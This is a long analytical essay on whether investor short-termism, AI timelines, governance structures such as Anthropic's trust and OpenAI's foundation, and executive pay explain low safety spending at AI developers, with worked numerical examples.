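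An investor's own forecast is the most direct evidence of how patient it is. Before a large purchase, a fund usually writes down what return it expects and how it will get its money out. A director negotiating a private round could ask to see this forecast and ask what the fund would pay if it had to keep the shares for ten years. If the fund would pay almost as much, it has good reason to care whether the company survives, but if it would pay only half, much of the price depends on selling sooner.

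## Whether short AI timelines remove the mismatch

An investor who plans to sell in five years still has a financial reason to support safety work if a catastrophe could happen in two. Sceptics of the short-termism claim can point to AI timelines, forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of capability. If dangerous systems arrive within a few years, the harm would fall within the ten-year life of a venture fund and probably within the current chief executive's time in office, so discounting would explain little of any shortfall in safety spending. The incidents of 2026 showed that some harm comes even sooner.

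The objection that short AI timelines remove the mismatch is largely right about discount rates, but it is much weaker for pressures tied to a particular date, such as a funding round. It also depends on investors sharing the short timelines that developers announce.

### The trillion-dollar harm in two years

In the ten-year example, a measure cut the chance of a $1 trillion harm by one percentage point, and the company could lose at most $200 billion. Moving the harm to two years from now changes the present values as follows.

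| Whose losses count | Discount rate | Harm in ten years | Harm in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society's | 2% | $8.2 billion | $9.6 billion |
| The company's | 2% | $1.64 billion | $1.92 billion |
| The company's | 12% | $0.64 billion | $1.59 billion |

The horizon now accounts for a factor of 1.2 instead of about 2.5, and its share of the gap, measured in logarithms, falls from 37 to 10 per cent. Even at a discount rate of 30 per cent, its share would be only 23 per cent. The externality still accounts for a factor of 5, because the owners can lose only a fifth of the total no matter when the harm occurs.

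Short-termism in the strict sense almost disappears. If the owners' cost of capital is 9 per cent, they would pay up to $1.68 billion for the measure, while a company with a hurdle rate of 12 per cent would pay up to $1.59 billion. The higher hurdle rate changes the decision only if the measure costs between $1.59 billion and $1.68 billion.

### Current forecasts

Some of the shortest detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. It forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful for writing code that a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

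In its August update, the AI Futures Project calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. One of its forecasters was more cautious, giving it a 60 per cent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 per cent chance by January 2035. These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so pauses like those of 2026 would delay its arrival.

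A panel of AI experts surveyed in April and May gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on sale that beats 90 per cent of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

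Part of the 22-year gap between mid-2028 and 2050 comes from different definitions. An AI that replaces programmers may still be worse than people at law or medicine, and under the panel's definition, AGI must also be affordable.

Most newer forecasts have short timelines. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said AGI was five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In October 2026 he predicted it within two to three years, defining it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). The Tom's Guide article adds that he has admitted using some urgent language to make governments and the public take AI seriously.

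The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in the same month. About 22 per cent thought that AGI already existed and another 24 per cent expected it within two years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The sample was small, and the survey defined AGI as only matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. In November, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported experts' view that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. This is the earliest plausible date, so it is not comparable with a median.

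Recent results favour the shorter forecasts somewhat. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, AI experts had done better, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But accuracy over 18 months is limited evidence about a date twenty years away.

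### How the verdict changes with the date

The table shows how much of the gap the horizon explains if the harm occurs at different dates, counting from the end of 2026, with the rest of the example unchanged. The last column shows how much of that share is strict short-termism, which comes from using a 12 per cent hurdle rate when the cost of capital is 9 per cent.

| Harm occurs | Forecast with a similar date | Horizon factor | Horizon's share | Strict short-termism |
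|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | Hassabis's earlier date for AGI | 1.2 | 10% | 3% |
| Start of 2030 | 60 per cent chance of an Automated Coder | 1.3 | 15% | 4% |
| 2039 | Expert panel's 25 per cent date | 3.4 | 43% | 12% |
| 2050 | Expert panel's median | 9.4 | 58% | 17% |
| 2065 | Expert panel's 75 per cent date | 38 | 69% | 20% |

If AGI arrives on the panel's median date, the horizon contributes more to the gap than the externality does. But most of the horizon's effect comes from discounting at the owners' ordinary cost of capital, so even someone who expects AGI in 2050 should not attribute most of the gap to hurdle rates.

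An analyst who is unsure when the harm will occur should discount each possible date separately and then average the present values, rather than average the dates first. If the harm is equally likely at the end of 2028 and in 2050, this method gives the horizon a share of 27 per cent, whereas using the average date of 2039 would give 43 per cent. The share is lower because, at a 12 per cent discount rate, the early harm makes up more than nine-tenths of the present value. A moderate chance of short timelines therefore considerably weakens the case against discount rates.

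### Two years is a long time for a manager

A discount rate gives events gradually less weight the further away they are, but many of the pressures on a developer depend only on what happens before a certain date. OpenAI has raised money every six to twelve months. Anthropic's founders will be free to sell all their shares by mid-November 2027, a year before the harm in the two-year example. Someone who will be judged or paid before the accident has little financial reason to prevent it, whether it is two years away or ten.

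Signal-jamming can make this effect large. In the earlier example, a manager who gave equal weight to today's share price and the company's true value required $2 of later benefit, in present value, for the last dollar of unseen safety spending. With a cost of capital of 9 per cent, that amounts to a hurdle rate of 54 per cent for a benefit two years away and 17 per cent for one ten years away. If the manager in the two-year example applied the same standard, short-termism would explain 28 per cent of the gap rather than 3 per cent.

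Short timelines therefore make it less informative to look at a company's official hurdle rate and more informative to look at when its managers and investors are rewarded. A director who expects danger by 2029 should spend less time on the budget's discount rate and more on what those people stand to gain before then.

### Reputation when little time remains

Reputation normally restrains companies because customers, staff and governments can punish them later. A developer that expects AI to transform its business within two years has fewer future dealings with these groups to lose.

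Suppose that hiding a failed safety test would gain a developer $3 billion, and that being found out would cost it $1 billion a year in lost trust. If the business goes on indefinitely, that loss has a present value of $8.3 billion at a discount rate of 12 per cent, so hiding the failure is unprofitable. If trust matters for only two more years, the present value falls to $1.7 billion and hiding the failure becomes profitable. It would be profitable even for an owner with a discount rate of zero, who would value the loss at $2 billion.

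This is a good reason to expect too little safety spending when timelines are short, but it does not support the claim about short-termism, because patient owners face the same temptation. Short timelines could also have the opposite effect, since a developer that expects governments to decide who may operate very powerful systems might value its reputation more as that decision approaches. The date AGI arrives matters less here than whether the developer's leaders expect to need anyone's trust afterward.

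### Research that cannot start late

Safety research takes time, so money that arrives just before the danger may come too late. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that researchers must solve the alignment problem before an AI takeover, so society should greatly increase its spending now. Its numerical results are extremely sensitive to how risk-averse people are, and they concern society's spending, not the time horizons of particular companies.

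OpenAI gave its superalignment team four years to solve the problem. If a new team started in January 2027 and also needed four years, it would finish in 2031, after Hassabis expects AGI to arrive. Hiring twice as many researchers would not necessarily halve the time, since some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. AI agents might speed up the work, but they could also make dangerous AI arrive sooner.

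Today's shortage of safety spending may also result from decisions managers made when the danger looked distant. Two surveys of machine learning researchers, published in 2018 and 2022, gave median dates of around 2060 for AI that outperforms people at all tasks. A manager who expected harm in 2060 and applied a 12 per cent discount rate in 2023 would have given that harm less than a thirtieth of the weight it has at 2 per cent. An investigator should therefore judge each past cut in safety spending by the timeline managers believed at the time.

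### What interest rates suggest about investors

Short timelines can influence investors only if investors believe them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that interest rates would be much higher if they did. People who expect to be far richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief reduces the supply of savings, so borrowers have to offer a higher return. In the simplest version,

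r = ρ + g/σ

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. A risk of extinction raises ρ. If ρ is 1 per cent and σ is 1, growth of 1 per cent a year gives an interest rate of 2 per cent, and the 30 per cent growth that some economists think AI could bring gives 31 per cent.

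Real interest rates are far below that. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year rate at 2.75 per cent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. An earlier online post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that if rates are low, either transformative AI is decades away or markets are badly wrong.

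The figure of 31 per cent assumes certainty, however. Suppose instead there is a 20 per cent chance that, by the time a bond pays out, people will be either dead or so rich that an extra dollar is worth almost nothing to them. Buyers would pay about 20 per cent less for the bond. That would raise the rate on a 30-year bond from a normal 2 per cent to only about 2.75 per cent. Halperin's figure is therefore compatible with a substantial chance of transformative AI within 30 years.

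Interest rates are better evidence against confident short timelines. A 50 per cent chance of either outcome within ten years would push the ten-year rate from 2 per cent to about 9 per cent. According to *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch 2026), many estimates of the long-run real rate in the United States have risen by only about 1 percentage point since 2020, and AI news does not explain the rise. The paper's own estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around AI news.

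That fall counts against the theory, which predicts that rates will rise when AI advances. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found a similar pattern around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the public site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

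Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors may take transformative AI seriously but cannot tell from their evidence what effects investors expect it to have. Progress in AI might reduce expected growth or the perceived risk of catastrophe, enrich wealthy people who save much of their income, or make government debt look safer. If these effects lower interest rates, low rates are weaker evidence of long timelines.

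The theory also has exceptions. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues concede that rates might not rise if AI created new goods that kept extra money valuable, or if people cared only about how their spending compared with other people's. Some people who fear extinction might also keep saving, because money is useful only in the futures they survive.

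The people who finance AI developers may not be the people who buy bonds. Nathan Benaich of the venture firm Air Street Capital predicted "AGI 2027" in October but did not define it, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. Technology companies' spending on AI also implies that they expect fast but very uncertain growth, according to Andrews and Farboodi's summary of Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*.

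If a developer's leaders expect danger in 2028 and its investors expect it in 2050, the investors will see a costly safety delay as protection against a distant event. Directors could ask whether the company uses the same timeline in its safety plans, financial forecasts and presentations to investors. If the company warns the public about 2028 but shows investors a plan with no allowance for a long pause, they have little reason to share its concern.

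### Capability may come long before harm

These forecasts give dates for capabilities, and the harm may come much later. A company might install an AI system in power grids or banks in 2028, and a hidden fault might cause harm only after operators had stopped checking the system's decisions. If that harm came in 2038, the horizon's share of the gap would return to 41 per cent, even though AGI had arrived early. A Boeing test pilot found a catastrophic response to the 737 MAX's flight software in 2012, six years before the first crash.

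The delay also determines who bears the loss. A venture fund that invested in 2024 would normally have sold its shares and returned the money by 2034, four years before the accident.

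## Founder control and mission-locked governance

A chief executive whom shareholders cannot dismiss is free to accept a year of poor financial results to make a model safer. Several AI developers have limited investors' power over such decisions, either by giving founders extra votes or by putting a body with a public mission in control. If impatient investors are the reason for low safety spending, these structures should help. How much they help depends on what the people in control want and who else can put pressure on them.

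Four questions show how well a structure insulates a company from its investors:

- **Who elects the directors?** The board supervises the chief executive and approves the largest decisions.
- **Who can remove the chief executive?** The board usually has this power, but it may not dare to use it if staff would leave in protest.
- **Who can change the rules?** If shareholders can vote a safeguard away, they have influence even if they never hold the vote.
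- **Who controls the next financing?** Investors without votes can still refuse to provide more money.

At OpenAI in 2023, directors with full legal control lost a dispute with the company's staff and an investor that had no votes. Outsiders tend to miss this kind of power because they judge a governance structure only by its election rules, which company documents describe most clearly.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

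Anthropic described five classes of share in its October 2026 prospectus.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 per cent on general matters, including the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
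| A | The public, founders and staff | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an attempt to adapt corporate governance to the challenges of very powerful AI. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that four of the trust's five seats were filled in late October, by global health charity head Neil "Buddy" Shah, national security expert Richard Fontaine, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees without a background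 in AI safety need someone to tell them when a test was rushed, so it matters whether they have their own staff.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei itself and would have to act through the directors it elects. Dismissing him would take four votes on a full board of seven. Amodei and his sister Daniela hold two of the three seats the trust does not fill, and the founders' votes decide the third, so all four of the trust's directors would probably have to agree.

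The trust can therefore lose its majority when a seat is vacant. A blogger writing as loops (2026) reported on 7 October in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left the trust's directors with three of the six occupied seats, and the company's charter let the chief executive break most ties.

Selling new shares does not dilute the founders' share, as it would ordinary founder stock. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of the seven control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If no majority agrees, the share's votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. Founders can lose their place if they leave the company or sell too many shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

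The share begins to expire when fewer than three founders or their successors remain. Lichtenberg says it ends 90 days later, while the Los Angeles Times says about three years later. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which slows an outsider's attempt to take over the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. KSL also reports that the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from a Nasdaq rule on independent nominating committees. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that helps choose directors.

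### When the trust can be overruled

Before the listing, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust's power, according to Fortune (2026). An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The pre-listing charter contained no investor override, according to loops, who inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

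Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the employees' Class E shares as carrying votes on specified protections. If Mowshowitz's reading is right, they could overrule the trust without any outside investor's consent. The trust would then be protected from an impatient fund, but the people its trustees are most likely to disagree with could still overrule it.

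Employees would decide such a dispute. They include the researchers who know most about the dangers, but most employees also own shares that a long delay for safety could make less valuable.

Supporters and critics of Anthropic's structure mostly agree that outside investors have little power over the company, but they disagree about whether its founders should have so much. A paper described in Fortune compares Anthropic with OpenAI and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. It considers Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but finds that neither company has resolved the tension between mission and profit. Reuters Breakingviews credits the structure with keeping outsiders from diverting Anthropic from its purpose, but adds that the outcome depends on seven fallible people, perhaps for decades.

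The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which could preserve the mission or make the trust less independent. Frazier also found no explicit requirement in the prospectus that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. Popular AI notes that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. The trust might therefore learn of a hurried release only afterwards, when replacing directors could no longer prevent it.

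### OpenAI's board and the crisis of 2023

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019, when it needed more money for computing power, it created a company that could take outside investment but capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and investors could not vote on the board's members.

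On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. Almost the whole staff threatened to leave, and within five days the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Most of the directors who had removed him left.

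Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about product safety, had prompted Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, although the crisis is often cited as a case of investors overturning a safety decision. The crisis better illustrates the limits of the board's legal control. The directors had every legal power they needed, but the company's value lay in people who could move to Microsoft within days, and Microsoft also supplied the computing power.

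In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. The foundation's safety and security committee can halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Normally, though, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

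Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the business's board meetings but has no vote.

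The restructuring also replaced the foundation's claim to everything above the profit caps with a 26 per cent stake. Suppose the caps had added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $3 trillion, the foundation would have received $2 trillion under the old terms but would now get $780 billion. If OpenAI paid out only $1 trillion, the foundation would have received nothing before and would now get $260 billion. (The example ignores a warrant that gives the foundation more shares if OpenAI's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.) The foundation therefore now gains less from enormous profits and more from smaller ones.

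OpenAI's rules could change again. A researcher who wrote a paper comparing the company with Anthropic told Fortune that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. Investors could then weaken the foundation without voting, by offering a low price.

### What public benefit status requires

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. State law does not specify how directors should balance shareholders' returns against the public purpose and other people's interests, and courts will generally accept any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest.

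Only shareholders, not customers or accident victims, can sue over how directors of a public benefit corporation balance profit against other interests. To sue, they must own at least 2 per cent of the company or, if it is listed, the lesser of 2 per cent and $2 million in shares. Public benefit status therefore allows directors to spend on safety but puts little legal pressure on them to do so.

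That permission is more useful against externalities than against short-termism. Directors of an ordinary company may already approve safety work that will repay its owners in ten years. They have much less freedom to approve work that mainly benefits other people. In 2024 a Delaware court dismissed a claim that Meta's directors should have considered the harm Meta did to its shareholders' other investments. The court held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that company.

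OpenAI accepted a stricter rule in its agreements with the attorneys general. On safety and security, directors of the business may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This should make an expensive delay easier to defend, but only if someone classifies the decision as a safety matter.

### Meta, Alphabet and Safe Superintelligence

The founders of Meta and Alphabet keep control through shares with ten votes each, rather than through a special trust or foundation. Ordinary shares have one vote or none. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg held about 61 per cent of Meta's votes with roughly 13 per cent of its shares, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half of Alphabet's votes. Both companies also earn enough to pay for much of their AI work themselves, so investors have less influence over their financing than over OpenAI's.

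At Meta, outside shareholders sometimes asked for more caution. The Straits Times reports that for years Meta resisted activist shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. Zuckerberg had enough votes to defeat any proposal he opposed, so the company could disregard their warnings. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety.

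Brin used his position at Alphabet to call for speed. In a February 2025 memo to Google's AI staff, reported by the New York Times, he wrote that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and recommended a 60-hour working week. No shareholder could have forced him to write this. Founder control also did not make Google DeepMind independent. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had rejected the lab's bid for a more autonomous legal structure, which its leaders had wanted partly because they thought a single company should not control powerful AI.

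Safe Superintelligence promises to insulate itself from short-term commercial pressure by selling nothing until it reaches its goal. It therefore has no quarterly sales to protect, but it still needs researchers. In 2025 Meta tried to buy the company and, after failing, hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross. Safe Superintelligence has published little about who elects its directors or can remove its chief executive.

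### Founder control as companies age

Extra votes for founders have become common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 per cent of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. Shares in technology companies with founder votes that listed since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over the three years after listing, while those in technology companies with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

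These returns do not prove that founder control caused the success. Founders of the most promising companies can demand extra votes because investors are competing to buy their shares. Three years is also too short to show whether a company has become complacent.

Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018) that companies with two classes of shares were worth more at listing, relative to their assets, than similar companies with one. This premium disappeared within about six to nine years and later tended to become a discount. Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely found a similar pattern in *Sticking around Too Long?* (2019), and reported that older companies with two classes also fell behind in innovation and productivity.

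Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel explain why the benefit of founder control might fade in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). A founder who was the best person to lead a company at 30 may not be the best at 60, and founders often sell shares over time, so they bear less of the cost of their mistakes. Bebchuk and Kastiel suggest that founders' extra votes should expire after a set period, such as ten years, unless outside shareholders agree to extend them.

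Anthropic's founder share has no fixed end date. If the usual pattern held, any advantage to the company's owners would be gone between 2032 and 2035. This would matter little if dangerous AI arrives by 2029, but a great deal if it arrives around 2050, the expert panel's median, because the founders' successors might hold the share by then. However, the studies measure a company's value to its shareholders, so they cannot show whether founder control makes the company safer for anyone else.

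### Companies owned by foundations

Denmark provides the best evidence on mission-locked ownership because foundations control many of its largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. A foundation has no owners, and its charter often requires it to keep control of the company.

Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that companies owned by foundations borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other companies. About 60 per cent lasted 40 years, compared with about 10 per cent of the others. Part of this gap may arise because founders are more likely to give a foundation a company that is already successful, and because a company that is not for sale cannot disappear in a takeover.

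The comparison fits OpenAI only partly. Danish foundations can be patient because their companies mostly fund growth from profits, while OpenAI relies on frequent funding rounds. Overlapping boards may also be a problem. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013) that Danish companies performed better when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management.

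Foundations also watch share prices. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 77 per cent of the votes in Novo Nordisk. In May 2025, after the shares had lost more than half their value in a year, the company announced that its chief executive would leave. That October most of the board resigned because the foundation wanted faster change. The foundation may have been right about the company's long-term prospects, but its chief executive could not safely ignore a falling share price.

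### What controllers do with their freedom

Insulation can lead to either more safety or less. Suppose, for example, that a two-month delay would cost Anthropic $5 billion in present value, but would save it $3 billion in expected accident losses and save other people $40 billion. Patient owners who cared only about money would refuse, because they would lose $2 billion overall. The founders own about an eighth of the company, so their combined loss would be about $250 million, or $50 million after they give away the shares they have pledged to charity. Founders who care about the public could therefore approve the delay at little cost to themselves. But they would lose just as little if they wasted $2 billion on being first with a new model.

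Bebchuk and Kastiel regard this gap between votes and financial stake as a danger to other shareholders. For a company that can harm outsiders, the gap is an advantage if its controllers are public-spirited. Evidence about the controllers' aims is therefore more useful than the percentage of votes they hold. Anthropic says it chose not to develop image and video models so it can direct computing power to research and safety, according to The Straits Times. That is mild evidence of restraint, although a company that sells mainly to businesses might have made the same choice for profit.

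Founders who control the board still face competitors. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' votes were meant to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. Those votes could not stop customers from leaving for OpenAI. Anthropic made its willingness to pause depend on its lead over rivals before it had public shareholders.

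Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading independent developers, differ more clearly in how much they depend on new money than in their charters. Anthropic had commitments of $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal, and its cash, credit lines and listing proceeds came to more than three times that amount. It can probably refuse an investor's demands for a couple of years. OpenAI's foundation can replace the whole board of the business, which Anthropic's trust cannot do, but OpenAI will need investors' money again sooner.

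The clearest evidence that a safeguard works is that it stops something the company's leaders want to do. At OpenAI, a regulator could ask whether the safety committee required the company to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra or only learned of the decision afterwards. At Anthropic, the most convincing evidence would be a board majority that blocked a release over the founders' objections and still held its seats a month later.

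## Patient capital and long-horizon incentives

Each remedy for low safety spending addresses a different cause. Requiring executives to hold their shares for longer, for example, does not change the deadline by which a venture fund must return money to its investors.

| Fault | Remedy | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Investors need their money back by a set date | Funds with no end date; sovereign or charitable money | The investor still presses for a sale, or sells in the first downturn |
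| Investors profit from quick resale | Shares that gain votes or payouts over time | Holders protect themselves against a fall in the price |
| Managers and staff can sell before harm occurs | Long holding periods; repayment after an incident | Cash bonuses grow, or executives borrow against locked shares |
| Pay depends on sales and release dates | Pay tied to safety measures | Scores improve but outside testers find as many problems as before |
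| Investors cannot see safety spending | Audited disclosure | Spending rises only because the definition has changed |
| Other people bear the harm | Liability, insurance and bonds | Policies exclude catastrophes, or careless companies pay no more |

### Investors who can wait

A fund with no end date can reinvest the proceeds of its sales instead of returning them after ten years. Sequoia, which owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, set up such a fund in 2021 so it could keep shares long after a company went public. Barrot found that funds without a deadline do not turn to older companies, which supports the design, although he did not study safety spending.

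These funds usually let their own investors withdraw money at intervals, which can force the funds to sell holdings at a bad time. In 2019 the British fund manager Neil Woodford had to freeze his main fund because investors wanted their money faster than he could sell its holdings, some of which were shares in unlisted companies. A director considering such an investor should ask how much notice its backers must give before withdrawing.

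Sovereign funds seldom face withdrawals, so a government may be willing to wait for profits. But if it wants its country to lead in AI, it may oppose a delay that a venture fund would accept.

Charitable money has so far been too scarce to replace commercial investment. In 2017 the charity Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and the charity's head joined OpenAI's board, but OpenAI's funding round of March 2026 was about 4,000 times as large as that grant. Debts can also force an investor to sell, whatever its intentions. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had promised his fortune to causes that included AI safety, invested about $500 million in Anthropic. FTX went bankrupt in 2022, and its administrators sold the shares in 2024 to repay creditors.

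Loyalty shares give existing investors a reason to stay. Under a 2014 French law, listed shares registered to the same owner for two years carry double votes unless shareholders decide otherwise. In 2015 the French state temporarily raised its stake in Renault from 15 to almost 20 per cent to stop the company from opting out. The law therefore gave more power to an already powerful owner whose aims were partly political. At Anthropic, extra votes for long-term investors would probably change little because the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board.

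Toyota tried another version of loyalty shares in 2015, selling shares that buyers could not freely resell for five years. The dividend rose each year, and at the end holders could ask for their purchase price back. Loyalty shares encourage care only if their owners can lose money, and these investors, despite their long horizons, had almost no reason to worry about the company's value unless it went bankrupt.

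### Pay for managers and staff

Britain's corporate governance code recommends that executives wait at least five years before they can sell shares they receive as pay, and that companies have a policy on executives' shareholdings after they leave. The best evidence for longer-term pay comes from Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal's *Does a long-term orientation create value?* (2017). They compared American companies where shareholder proposals for such pay narrowly passed with those where they narrowly failed. Companies where the proposals passed later had higher valuations and profits, and invested more in innovation.

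At an AI developer, employees' shares should vest early but stay locked, so that they can't be sold until later. Early vesting would let a researcher who resigned over a safety decision keep them. Locking everyone's shares would make it harder to hire people whom rivals offer cash, so the rule is better suited to those who can hurry a release or cut a safety budget than to the whole staff.

Since 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to recover bonuses that executives received because of accounting errors, which is often called a clawback. The rule does not cover safety incidents. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job after the 737 MAX crashes but left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits.

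A clawback that covers only accounting errors can even make hidden cuts more attractive. Lilian Chan and colleagues found in 2015 that companies with such clawbacks manipulated their accounts less after adopting them, but did more to raise profits by changing their operations, such as by cutting research.

Pay tied to safety scores can reward the wrong thing. In 2010 an explosion on Transocean's Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. Transocean still paid its executives safety bonuses for that year because its overall rates of recorded and potentially severe incidents had been good. A bonus based on an AI developer's benchmark scores could fail in the same way. A bonus would be harder to manipulate if it depended on problems found by outside testers who chose their tests after the company had finished the model.

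Shareholders may soon find it harder to check any of these arrangements. In November, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2026), which regulates US securities markets, proposed that companies should usually disclose the pay of two named executives instead of five or more. Companies could then leave out the head of research or product, who may have more influence over a release date than the finance chief. According to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), another proposal would give all newly listed companies at least five years of lighter disclosure, so it could apply to Anthropic despite the company's size. During that time, companies would not have to hold shareholder votes on pay or explain pay in detail.

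### A five-year rule in numbers

Suppose an executive owns $40 million of shares in a developer worth $200 billion, and can release a model now or test it for three more months. An early release raises the share price by 10 per cent, but the rise later fades to 2 per cent, which reflects extra sales. Releasing early also adds 4 percentage points to the chance of a serious incident within five years, which would cut the share price by 60 per cent.

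The rule requires the executive to hold all the shares for five years, even after leaving the company, and to surrender them if the incident occurs. The table shows the present value of the executive's expected gain or loss from releasing early.

| | No rule, sells at once | Must hold | Must hold and repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher share price | +$4.0 million | +$0.8 million | +$0.8 million |
| Higher risk of an incident | – | –$1.0 million | –$1.6 million |
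| Total | +$4.0 million | –$0.2 million | –$0.8 million |

Small gaps in the rule could make it ineffective. If the holding period ended on departure, an executive who left after a year would bear only about a fifth of the added risk and gain roughly $0.6 million from the early release. A $1 million cash bonus for releasing on time would also outweigh the $0.8 million loss. The board would have to abolish the bonus rather than make it repayable, because the incident that would trigger repayment probably won't happen.

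The rule's effect also depends on the executive's own estimate of the danger. An executive who thinks hurrying adds 1 percentage point to the risk instead of 4 would expect to gain $0.4 million even with repayment. Overconfident executives would therefore release early under a rule that restrained others.

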